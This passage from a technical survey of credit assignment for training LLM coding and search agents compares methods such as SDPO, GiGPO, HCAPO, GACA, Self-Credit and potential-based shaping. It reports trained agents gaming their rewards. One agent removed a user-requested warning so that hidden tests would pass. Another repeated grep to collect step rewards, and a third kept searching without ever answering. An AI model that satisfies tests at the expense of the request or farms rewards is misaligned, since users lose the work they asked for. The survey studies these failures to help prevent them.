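| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

The last two columns show that information about the failure made retries worse for the untrained model and the GRPO model. Only the model trained on retries benefited from it. The two-attempt comparison therefore slightly overstates *FC-SWE*'s advantage. If the GRPO model makes a fresh second attempt without this information, it reaches about 50.3%, and the gap shrinks from 4.3 points to about 2.5.

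The failed patch seems to be less useful than the test output. The *FC-SWE* model recovered in 20.4% of cases when given only the test output and in 15.7% when given only the patch, which is lower than its rate with no information. Seeing a rejected patch may lead the model to repeat it. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the GRPO model submitted essentially the same change again.

In another training run, Liufu and colleagues kept the retries but removed the information about the failure. That model scored 40.4% on first attempts and recovered in 12.6% of cases when given the test output. So the extra attempts may account for about half of the gain on first attempts, while learning to use feedback requires practice with it.

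Separate rewards also seem to matter. When both attempts in a recovered pair received a reward of 1, recovery fell from 20.4% to 17.7% in a single evaluation run. Both *FC-SWE* and its GRPO baseline assign an advantage of −5 to the tokens of any message with an invalid tool call, whatever the outcome. Without this penalty, the success rate in training with shared rewards fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three updates. Liu and colleagues had found a similar weakness when successful attempts contained malformed commands.

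The gain over GRPO remains uncertain. *FC-SWE* used up to twice as many training attempts, each method had only one training run, and the researchers chose the final checkpoint partly by its results on 100 of the 500 benchmark tasks. The baseline is also low. Liu and colleagues brought the same starting model to 62.0% with outcome rewards alone, although under their settings it scored 47.4% before training, compared with 27.9% in *FC-SWE*.

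The retry scores also assume that the agent can read the output of the benchmark's hidden tests. With this feedback and up to eleven attempts, the *FC-SWE* model solved 70.7% of tasks and the GRPO model 67.3%. A user with such tests could get similar help, but many users don't have them. Feedback of this kind can also lead an agent to satisfy the tests at the expense of the request. The Astropy issue discussed warning users before a change in behavior. The *FC-SWE* model's first patch included a warning and failed the tests, and its second patch removed the warning and passed.

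### Re-reading a failed attempt with the feedback

An agent can also learn from feedback without trying again. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026), the model processes its failed answer again with the feedback in its prompt. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the same model with additional information, here the feedback.

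In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes a range that ends at n + 1. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher doesn't write a new answer. At each position in the old one, it calculates how likely every possible next token would be, given the feedback. If v is a token, h the text before it and f the feedback, the advantage of v is

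$$A(v)=\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid h,f)}{\pi(v\mid h)}$$

A token whose probability falls from 60% to 10% in light of the feedback gets a credit of −1.79, and one whose probability stays the same gets 0. In the example, the probabilities change most where the range ends. The method, called SDPO, thus assigns credit to individual tokens, even if no attempt succeeds. It also takes little extra computation, because scoring existing text is much faster than writing it.

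On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a tuned version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. (The training feedback came from a random half of the tests that decide the final score, so this isn't a measure of performance on unfamiliar tests.)

Much of this gain depends on tasks that the model sometimes solves. If another attempt in the group succeeds, SDPO gives it to the teacher as a sample solution. The trained model reached 39.9% within 60 updates with only error output, 42.6% with only sample solutions, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed answer to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, much as the failed patch hurt retries in *FC-SWE*.

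A separate experiment tested whether SDPO can start learning before it has any successes. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They trained on one problem at a time, using the feedback from each failure. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the earlier feedback in view. One problem was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts. The teacher usually couldn't solve these problems at first, but its judgments about individual tokens still pushed the model in a helpful direction. The sample is small, however, and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods eventually solved.

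SDPO relies on feedback that reveals what went wrong and on a model that can interpret it. A test failure shows where a program broke, which may be far from the decision that caused the problem. If the teacher identifies the wrong line as the cause, training makes that line less likely, and the outcome reward doesn't correct the mistake unless the developer adds that reward back to the training objective. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Training can also become unstable if the teacher changes along with the student. Training with an unrestricted copy of the current model as the teacher reached 36.1% before diverging, while training with a frozen teacher reached 48.8%.

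Better feedback doesn't always produce a better model. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors. SDPO scored 26.3% when given compiler messages, error traces and running times, but 30.4% when given the original prompt and no feedback. The scores varied a lot between runs, but the version without feedback did better in all three.

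These answers were single programs, whereas an agent gets feedback after every command, which makes it possible to narrow down what went wrong. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) shows the teacher the result of each action and has it reassess only that action. This needs no reference solution, but an action's immediate output may reveal little about its effect on the final result.

### When the teacher sees the answer

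Most software training tasks come with a verified fix, so a developer can also show the teacher the answer. *SWE-Ladder* (2026), from Zhejiang University, found that this teaches the wrong habits. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO plus a teacher that saw the complete fix at every step. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.6% to 12.4%, compared with 10.4% for GRPO alone. But the share of attempts in which the agent successfully reran its own reproduction script after its last edit fell from 22.6% to 16.2%. A teacher that has the fix favors editing over searching and checking, and the student learns this preference without having the fix.

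*SWE-Ladder* therefore limits what the teacher sees at each stage. The teacher gets only the names of the changed files and the affected lines while the agent looks for the fault, the failing tests while the agent reproduces the error, and the fix while the agent writes the patch. Training covers these stages in that order, and GRPO continues throughout. This raised the score to 16.4% and successful checking to 30.0%. Reversing the order gave 11.4%, and training all stages at once gave 12.4%.

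These numbers come from single training runs of one small model, and the GRPO baseline was weak. It used groups of only four attempts, and at a 10% success rate such a group has a 34% chance of containing at least one success. By the end of training, its average attempt had grown from 26.5 to 82.9 steps, and only 36.0% of attempts finished within the limits. The comparison between the two kinds of teacher is more informative because both worked from the same fixes.

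Work on mathematics gives further reason to doubt that students learn what the teacher was shown. Shrestha and Tessier found in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) that a solution to a different problem could train the student better than the correct solution. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as teachers that saw the solution. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student didn't, which suggests that the student was learning the teacher's way of reasoning.

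In the same study, students learned to predict a correction at the right place in a text but didn't reliably make it when they wrote freely. This resembles the skill in *POPE* that worked only with a hint, but here the hint was never in the student's prompt. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the agent will behave differently on its own. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a related problem, *leakage*, where the student learns shortcuts that rely on information it won't have later.

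### A hint at one faulty step

*Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026 by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a more targeted use of self-distillation. It reports that attempts in training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's developers add a short written hint at the step where the model could have done better, and the model with the hint acts as teacher to the same model without it. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's for that step only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole attempt.

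In an example from Cursor, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the message "Tool not found", and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. A hint that lists the available tools makes the model more likely to call a valid one instead, and the training update teaches it to make the same choice without the hint. Cursor also used the method for coding style and for how the model communicates, which tests of the finished code don't measure.

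TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to two research papers that Cursor cites. The method closely resembles SDPO, but uses a written hint instead of the error output. The text of Cursor's post doesn't report how well the method works. It doesn't compare the method with a run without hints, or say who or what wrote the hints, how the developers found the faulty steps, or how often a hint was wrong. Cursor had published a more detailed account of the previous model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

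Independent tests can't fill this gap because they measure the finished model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so the score doesn't show what the hints contributed.

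The method also requires the developers to know which step was wrong. In the tool example, an error message from the sandbox identifies the mistake, but a poor database design chosen at step 50 produces no error message, and the problems it causes may not appear until hundreds of steps later.

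## Can credit be divided by comparing attempts at the same task?

Group-relative training already samples several attempts at each task, but it compares only their final results. If two attempts reach the same situation and then continue differently, their results show which choice worked better from there. Several methods divide credit this way, without a hint or a reference solution. They have done well in simulated households and shops, where attempts keep returning to the same situations. In a large repository, attempts seldom reach the same situation, and deliberately making them do so takes computation that grows with the square of the attempt's length.

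Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the duration bug, each ten steps long. Six never find the faulty line and fail. Attempts A and B both find it within five steps, without changing any files. At step 6, A applies the minus sign to the whole duration, and it later passes. B's edit fixes "-1:30" but breaks "1:30", so B fails. GRPO gives every step of A an advantage of +2.65 and every step of B, including its correct diagnosis, an advantage of −0.38.

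### Matching states across attempts

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adds a comparison at shared states. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the procedure. The software collects all the steps, across the group, at which the environment showed the agent the same observation. For each of these steps it calculates the discounted return g, which is the final reward multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every step still to come. It then compares the returns with one another:

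$$A_t=A^{\text{attempt}}+\omega\,A_t^{\text{step}},\qquad A_t^{\text{step}}=\frac{g_t-\bar g}{\sigma_g},\qquad g_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

At step 6, A's return is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 0.81, and B's is 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1. With ω = 1, A's edit gets a total of +3.65 and B's gets −1.38, so the update puts extra weight on the point where the two attempts diverge. All eight attempts also share the starting state, so their first commands get extra credit too. If all eight began with the same command, these extra credits cancel out.

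GiGPO still can't reward a good step in a failed attempt. B's return is 0 at every step, which can't be above the average return because no return is negative. B's diagnosis therefore keeps its negative advantage.

Methods such as SALT and GraphGPO join matched states into a graph, which allows a different calculation. In a simple version, the value of a state is the share of attempts through it that pass. The starting state has a value of 1/8, and the state where A and B meet has a value of 1/2, so reaching that state is worth +3/8 in both attempts. From there, A gains 1/2 and B loses 1/2. The totals are +7/8 for A and −1/8 for B, which still equal each attempt's reward minus the group's average, but the diagnosis now gets positive credit in both attempts. However, the value of 1/2 is a weak estimate because it comes from only two attempts. When only one attempt visits a state, the state's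 only value estimate is that attempt's own result, so the +3/8 can't be divided among the five steps that earned it.

These calculations need frequent matches, which occur in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. In a sample of 1,269 steps by a trained agent, 96.3% had a match in another attempt. The simulation has few locations and a fixed list of available actions, so different attempts often reach the same situation, such as standing in front of the same cabinet. In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 86.7% with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 90.8% and 77.6%.

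Attempts in a repository have much less in common. Before the first edit, the files are the same in every attempt, but one agent may print lines 1 to 80 of a file while another prints lines 40 to 120. After the first edit, even a different variable name makes two projects differ. Requiring identical histories leaves very few matches over long stretches. If two attempts choose the same command 80% of the time, their histories are identical after 20 steps in only about 1% of cases. A looser rule finds more matches, but some will be false. Two quite different edits can both produce the output "1 failed, 41 passed", and the next step's chances of success may differ greatly between them. HGPO, a successor to GiGPO, is designed to limit such errors in ALFWorld and similar tasks by also considering the preceding history.

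*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested GiGPO on tasks where states rarely repeat. In BrowseComp-Plus, an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO beat GRPO there with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% to 33.3%) but trailed it with an 8-billion-parameter model (26.1% to 27.7%). On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing, GRPO training raised a model's score from 23.4% to 34.3%, while GiGPO training lowered it to 13.3%. Poor matches are a likely cause, though the discount, which favors early answers, may also have contributed. After GiGPO training, the smaller model's attempts on BrowseComp-Plus averaged only 6.7 turns, compared with 10.8 after GRPO.

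The discount would also need changing for long software tasks. With γ = 0.95, a final reward of 1 is discounted to a millionth about 270 steps before the end. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale only until the returns become as small as the constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Researchers have nevertheless tried GiGPO and GraphGPO on software tasks, and the next section gives the scores.

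### Branching from a chosen step

Training software can create comparable attempts by returning to a state and running the policy from it several times. VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, estimates the value of an unfinished solution by averaging the rewards of such continuations. This average replaces the estimate from PPO's critic. Zhang reports that VinePPO did better than PPO on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

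In the example, suppose that K is 4 and that three of the four continuations from the state before step 6 pass, so that state's value is 0.75. After A's edit, all four continuations pass. After B's edit, only one does, because the agent sometimes notices the broken test and repairs it. A's edit changes the value by +0.25 and B's by −0.5. If the value at the start is 1/8, as before, the diagnosis gets +0.625 in both attempts. Zhang describes using the same measurement differently, by subtracting the value before a step from the attempt's final result. Under that rule, B would again get negative credit in steps 1 to 5, and luck later in the attempt would affect the credit for every step.

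The cost follows from the length of the continuations. A continuation from step t runs for about T − t more steps, or T/2 on average. K continuations from each of T steps therefore take about KT²/2 steps, compared with T for the original attempt:

$$\frac{K\,T^2/2}{T}=\frac{K\,T}{2}$$

The table uses K = 4 and the earlier assumption of 2,000 tokens per step.

| Steps in the attempt | Extra steps | Cost relative to the original | Extra tokens |
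|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 40 times | 1.6 million |
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 times | 40 million |
| 3,000 | 18 million | 6,000 times | 36 billion |

This branching is for one attempt, and a training group has at least eight. The resulting estimates are also very imprecise. With four continuations, the standard error of a value near 0.5 is 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between two neighboring values is 0.35. Most single steps in a long attempt change the chance of success by far less. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes 200 continuations from each state, 50 times as many.

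Branching from only a few steps takes much less computation. Four continuations from each of ten evenly spaced steps take about 20 times the original computation, whether the attempt has 100 steps or 3,000. A *rollout tree* saves more by reusing the branches as training attempts. Suppose every branch splits in two at three evenly spaced points, giving eight complete attempts. The first quarter of the task runs once, the second twice, the third four times and the last eight times, for a total of 3.75T steps. Eight separate attempts take 8T. The tree also contains seven forks where both sides started from the same state, so the software can compare the average results on each side. TEMPO, a tree method for reasoning that Zhang describes, passes results from the ends of the branches back to the forks in this way. The attempts are less varied, however, because all eight share the first quarter.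 If the agent settles on the wrong file there, all eight are likely to fail.

The branch points still have to be chosen, and the agent's own uncertainty is a natural candidate for choosing them. Zhang reports that CARL, which updates the policy only on actions the policy was uncertain about, matched full training in its tests with 72% fewer gradient updates. This result doesn't show that the uncertain actions determined the outcome.

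*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* directly tests whether the choice of action matters more at surprising steps. The researchers took two steps from each of 32 ALFWorld attempts and called a step surprising if the policy had given its text a low probability. When they sampled new actions from the same states, two samples disagreed 17.9% of the time at the more surprising step of each pair and 10.4% at the other. They then restored the states and continued from different actions to measure how much the choice mattered. The estimated effect was slightly smaller at the surprising steps, but the margin of error was far too wide to tell whether the difference was real. In 47 of the 64 states, all eight sampled actions were the same, so there was nothing to compare by branching. Surprise may therefore help a developer avoid wasted branches,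 but there is no evidence yet that it identifies the steps where the choice matters most.

That test used a simulator, where restoring a state is easy. All 1,024 branches passed checks that the observation, the available actions, the model's input and the simulator's internal state were the same as before. Restoring a state is also easy in mathematics, because the software can give the unfinished solution back to the model as text.

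Restoring an earlier state of a software project takes more than copying its files. If the agent started a test database in the background at step 3, copying the files does not restore the running database. A continuation would fail to connect to it, and the measured value of the state would be too low. The branch also needs the same installed packages, environment settings and temporary files. Developers can save an image of the whole machine, including its memory, but this does not restore an outside service such as a package server unless they have replaced it with a copy they control. They can instead rerun the logged commands from the start, but this works only if each command has the same effect the second time. By the identification results in the section on noise, a branch from a merely similar state may not measure the effect of the step at all.

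### Scoring steps in hindsight

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid both matching and branching by estimating how likely each action was, given the result. In the underlying theory, this probability is compared with the action's overall probability. If an agent took an action 10% of the time overall but 30% of the time in successful attempts, the action was three times as common in successes as overall and deserves more credit.

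Their method, HCAPO, approximates this with the policy itself. After an attempt, the software adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and has the model calculate the probability of every action already taken. No new text is necessary, so this adds only about 8.3% to the total training time. For each action, HCAPO averages the log-probabilities of its tokens, divides by 5 to soften the differences, and converts the result back into a score s. It then computes

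$$\rho_t=\frac{s_t}{\bar s}\ \text{, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2},\qquad Q_t=\rho_t\,\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

where s̄ is the average score in the attempt. HCAPO compares Q with its average over the group, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. It also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts, so that a low score can't turn a success into a penalty.

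HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt, whereas the theory divides by the action's own probability before the outcome was known. Tan and colleagues use the average as a stand-in because they consider the original probability intractable. But this substitution can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose attempt A consisted of a routine test run and a decisive edit. The tokens in the test run have a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while those in the edit rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Because only the edit became more likely, the theory favors it, but HCAPO gives the test run a ratio of 1.11 and the edit a ratio of 0.89. SDPO, the self-distillation method in the previous section, does compare each token's probability with and without the extra information.

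In attempt B, R is 0, so Q is 0 at every step, whatever the model's assessment of that step. HCAPO therefore can't separate B's good diagnosis from its bad edit, and it adds nothing to a group in which every attempt fails. In long attempts, the discount can also outweigh the model's assessment. The ratio is limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, so it can favor one step over another by at most a factor of 1.5, whereas over 100 steps the discount favors the last step over the first by a factor of about 160.

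HCAPO outperformed GRPO on short tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, its success rate in ALFWorld was 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. In WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated online store for a product that fits a description, HCAPO's success rate was 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. HCAPO also shortened WebShop attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. On question answering with a search tool, limited to four turns, it averaged 48.3%. GiGPO's results were close to HCAPO's on all three, at 90.8%, 72.8% and 47.2%, and the differences between the two methods in ALFWorld and WebShop are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

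One refinement, averaging each step's credit with the next step's, helped more. The model had scored the final action of a household task as useful but scored preparatory actions, such as walking to the sink, too low. Averaging raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 91.4% to 96.9% in ALFWorld, though the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points. The averaging passes credit back only one step, so it does not bridge gaps of hundreds of steps.

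### Mixing attempt-level and step-level credit

GACA (granularity-adaptive credit assignment) starts from GiGPO's two comparisons and changes how much each one counts at each step. Attempt-level credit is available everywhere but treats all steps alike. Step-level credit is more specific but often depends on a handful of matching steps. GACA replaces GiGPO's fixed sum with a weighted average:

$$A_t=(1-w_t)\,A^{\text{attempt}}+w_t\,A_t^{\text{step}},\qquad w_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1)$$

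Here c is the step's surprise divided by the average surprise in the attempt, where surprise is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the policy generated. A step with average surprise gets a weight of 0.75, and a step with twice the average surprise depends only on step-level credit.

If both edits at step 6 were twice as surprising as the average step, A's edit would get +1 instead of GRPO's +2.65, and B's would get −1 instead of −0.38. This correction is sensible because an attempt that has already found the faulty line is more likely to pass than one of the original eight, so its success should earn less credit and its failure more blame. B's diagnosis still can't get positive credit, because GACA averages two numbers that are both negative in a failed attempt.

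The experiments in ALFWorld compared different weights with everything else held constant. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the evaluations used 128 tasks.

| Weight on step-level credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| 0.5 at every step | 93.1% |
| 0.75 at every step | 92.4% |
| All of it | 84.6% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA's weights | 96.9% |

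Combining the two kinds of credit clearly beat using either alone. The advantage of adaptive weights over a fixed 0.5 is less certain, because each row comes from one training run. The shuffled weights have the same average as GACA's but did worse than a constant 0.75, so it seems that either the placement of the weights matters or results vary widely between runs by chance.

GACA adds only about 0.09 seconds of computation to a 372-second training cycle. But for a step without a match, it compares the step's discounted return with the average over all steps for the same task, which mostly repeats the attempt-level comparison. In a repository where most steps have no match, the adaptive weights would therefore have little step-level credit to mix in.

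GACA and HCAPO also use the policy's probabilities in nearly opposite ways. HCAPO gives an action more credit if the model assigns it a high probability in hindsight. GACA examines unlikely actions more closely, but compares results to determine whether they were good.

### Letting the agent cite its important steps

Yin and colleagues have the agent itself make a first guess about which steps were important. Their search agents run out of context during an attempt, so the agents periodically replace their history with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In *Self-Credit*, each summary ends with a list of the steps whose findings the agent considers decisive, usually two to five. If the list is in the wrong format, the whole attempt gets no reward.

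An agent that earns extra credit for cited steps could simply cite everything, or cite the wrong ones with confidence. The training software therefore checks each citation against the other attempts at the same task. It multiplies the step's GRPO advantage by a weight:

- 2.5 in a successful attempt, if at least two successes and no failures cite a matching step;
- 1 in a successful attempt, if a failure also cites one;
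- 1.5 for other cited steps in a successful attempt;
- 1.5 in a failed attempt, if at least two failures and no successes cite a matching step, falling to 1 over the course of training;
- 1 for everything else.

Suppose A and B both cite the diagnosis and their own edits. Because B failed and also cites the diagnosis, the diagnosis gets no bonus in A, and its advantage there stays at +2.65. Only A cites the correct edit, so that edit's advantage rises to 1.5 × 2.65, or +3.97. B's diagnosis and edit both stay at −0.38. If another failed attempt had made and cited the same bad edit, the edit's penalty would be up to 1.5 times as large. The weights are always positive, so Self-Credit never changes the direction of an update, and it also discourages the diagnosis in B.

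This method still needs matches, but it compares what actions found, while GiGPO looks for attempts in which the agent was in the same state before acting. Two searches match if at least 60% of the documents that either returned appear in both results, and two page visits match if they opened the same document, even if the agents found it by very different routes. For software, a similar rule could match steps that opened the same function or exposed the same failing test, though edits would still be hard to compare. The method also treats the contributions of different steps as independent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an approximation, since an agent can open a document only after a search has found it.

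On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 47.0% with the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.4% for ECHO, the best competing method. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit scored 40.6% and ECHO scored 32.1%. The fairest baseline for credit assignment is SUPO, which also trains the agent to summarize but gives all steps the same advantage.

| Training method | 32 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
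|---|---|---|
| SUPO: summaries, equal credit | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Bonus for every cited step in successes, no check against other attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Self-Credit without penalties for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |

For the smaller model, trusting its citations without checking them worked worse than giving all steps equal credit. Comparing attempts made the citations useful, and the penalties for steps that recur in failures mattered most. Without those penalties, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to keep searching and never give an answer. The test set has only 83 questions, so the smaller model's lead of 8.5 points over SUPO amounts to about seven of them. Self-Credit also led on two sets of research questions, scoring 39.2% on GAIA versus 34.3% for GRPO, and 16.7% on xBench-DeepSearch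 versus 12.0% for GiGPO.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Zhang audited a fixed set of 42 papers on credit assignment for the details that readers need to judge the results, including the choice of baseline, whether the methods had equal budgets, how the paper measured uncertainty, and how much extra computation the new method took. Zhang draws no ranking from the papers' scores because their models, tasks and budgets differ. Zhang asks for an experiment that changes only the credit rule, and keeps the model, data, optimizer and number of attempts the same, to show that better credit caused a gain.

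The household and shopping results show why. In the table below, the GRPO scores and the first two GiGPO rows come from earlier publications, and nobody reran those experiments when testing the newer methods.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, as Tan and colleagues quote it | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
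| GiGPO, as the GACA paper quotes it | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, updated software and longer history | 93.3% | 95.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

HCAPO's 73.8% for the larger model in WebShop beats the GiGPO score that Tan and colleagues quote and loses to the one in the GACA paper. Updated software and a longer window of recent history lifted GiGPO itself by 6.6 points in ALFWorld for the smaller model, more than most of the gaps between methods. (In WebShop, the updated version also allowed 30 steps instead of 15.)

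GACA's lead over GRPO shrinks further under a fair comparison. Without any step-level credit, GACA is close to plain GRPO, yet that version reached 85.9% in ALFWorld, compared with the published GRPO score of 72.8%. More than half of the 24-point gain therefore came without GACA's credit rule. GACA also trained the smaller model for 300 updates, whereas the original GiGPO used 150, and its best checkpoint was chosen by score on the evaluation tasks. At update 150, GACA had reached 92.2%, only two points above updated GiGPO with the same history length. Three evaluations of that checkpoint ranged from 89.1% to 97.7%.

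Yin and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, with the same number of updates and of attempts per task, and averaged the main results over three seeds. But after training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9 turns per question with Self-Credit and 13.4 with SUPO, so some of the gain may come from searching longer. Better credit could have taught the model to do this, but longer searches also take more computation.

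The best evidence for dividing credit between steps is therefore the internal comparisons, such as GACA's 7-point gain from adding GiGPO's step-level credit at a fixed weight of 0.5. But these comparisons come from tasks much shorter than repository work. The trained agents averaged about ten steps per attempt in GACA's ALFWorld sample, about six in HCAPO's WebShop tasks, and just under 40 in Self-Credit's BrowseComp-Plus tasks. The SWE-bench agents that Zhang cites averaged 64 steps.

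## Can a project's own tests and files supply intermediate rewards?

Attempts at a software task rarely pass through the same state, but training software can measure each one's progress. It can run the hidden tests after every edit and check whether the agent has opened the files the developers changed in their fix. In one direct test on tasks of about 100 steps, rewarding this kind of progress raised benchmark scores by between four and five points. Rewarding progress also gives the agent new ways to earn reward without solving the task, so much of the work on these methods goes into preventing that.

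### Counting the tests that pass

The simplest form of partial credit replaces the pass-or-fail reward with the fraction of hidden tests that the finished code passes. Failed attempts that pass different fractions of the tests then get different rewards, so a group with no successes can still provide a training signal.

But the plain fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of progress on a bug. Suppose an issue has 4 Fail-to-Pass tests for the bug and 200 Pass-to-Pass tests for existing behavior. The unchanged code already passes 200 of the 204, or 98%. Group-relative training also magnifies small differences. Suppose eight attempts all fail, but one of them fixes a single Fail-to-Pass test and the other seven fix none. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and gives that one attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success would get.

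Partial credit doesn't reliably help either. It slightly lowered Pu and colleagues' score in AppWorld, and it still applies to the whole attempt.

### What happens when every tidy step earns a reward

A developer can instead reward individual steps. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in at most 15 turns. The model earned 0.1 for a correctly formatted step, 0.1 if its tool call ran without an error, and another 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool. At the end, it got 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for not submitting.

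With these rewards simply added together, the share of attempts that the agent submitted fell from 47.6% to 1.4% within 100 updates. The agent had learned to run the search command `grep` repeatedly until it ran out of turns, because this earned more than submitting a failing patch early. An agent that submits a failing patch after five steps collects about 2 points, while one that searches for all 15 steps collects 6 and loses 2 for not submitting, for a total of 4.

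Sun and colleagues' remedy, gated reward accumulation (G-RA), gives the agent step rewards only if it submits a patch that changes something. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 updates. This prevented the collapse, but the model did not get better at fixing bugs. It solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified both before and after this training.

### Rewards that cancel out

Researchers had run into the same problem decades earlier. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures to the form of the extra rewards. In one, which Klassen (2016) describes in a lecture on the paper, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it received a reward for moving toward its goal and no penalty for moving away.

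Their solution is *potential-based shaping*. The developer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, which measures how promising the state is, and rewards each step with the change in potential. If Φ<sub>t</sub> is the potential after step t, then without discounting

$$r_t=\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+(\Phi_T-\Phi_{T-1})=\Phi_T-\Phi_0$$

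Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The cyclist now loses as much reward on one half of the circle as it gains on the other.

The starting potential Φ<sub>0</sub> is the same for all attempts at a task. If the developer also sets the potential to 0 when an attempt ends, the last step's extra reward cancels the earlier ones, leaving a total of −Φ<sub>0</sub> whatever the agent does. The policy that was best without the extra rewards is therefore still best. With a discount factor γ, the extra reward for a step is γΦ<sub>t</sub> − Φ<sub>t−1</sub>, and the terms cancel in the same way. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless the developer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, may make a worse policy look best.

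Exact shaping would have no effect on GRPO, which uses only the total reward of each attempt. Shaping adds a constant −Φ<sub>0</sub> to that total, and the constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. If each action instead gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, shaping adds −Φ<sub>t−1</sub> to the credit for step t. This term depends only on what happened before the action, so it works as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. Shaping can still reduce noise or help a critic learn sooner. But intermediate rewards can change the average direction of a policy-gradient update only if the method gives up part of exact shaping's guarantee.

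### Potentials for files and tests

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a method for software agents on this idea. It uses one potential for finding the right files and another for passing tests.

The file potential is the average score of the files that matter for the task, which the researchers identify from the developers' fix or from notes in the dataset. A file scores 0.2 once its path has appeared in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. Each file keeps its highest score, so opening it again adds no reward.

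The test potential depends on p, the share of Fail-to-Pass tests that the code now passes, and b, the share of Pass-to-Pass tests that it has broken:

$$\Phi^{\text{test}} = p-0.1\cdot[\,b>0\,]-0.5\,b$$

The bracket is 1 if the agent has broken any test and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has fixed two of the four Fail-to-Pass tests and broken one of the 200 other tests. Then p is 0.5, b is 0.005, and the potential is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0025, or 0.3975. Without the fixed penalty of 0.1, breaking that test would lower the potential by only 0.0025. For bug fixes, the total potential is 0.05 times the file potential plus 0.2 times the test potential, so the tests in this example contribute 0.0795.

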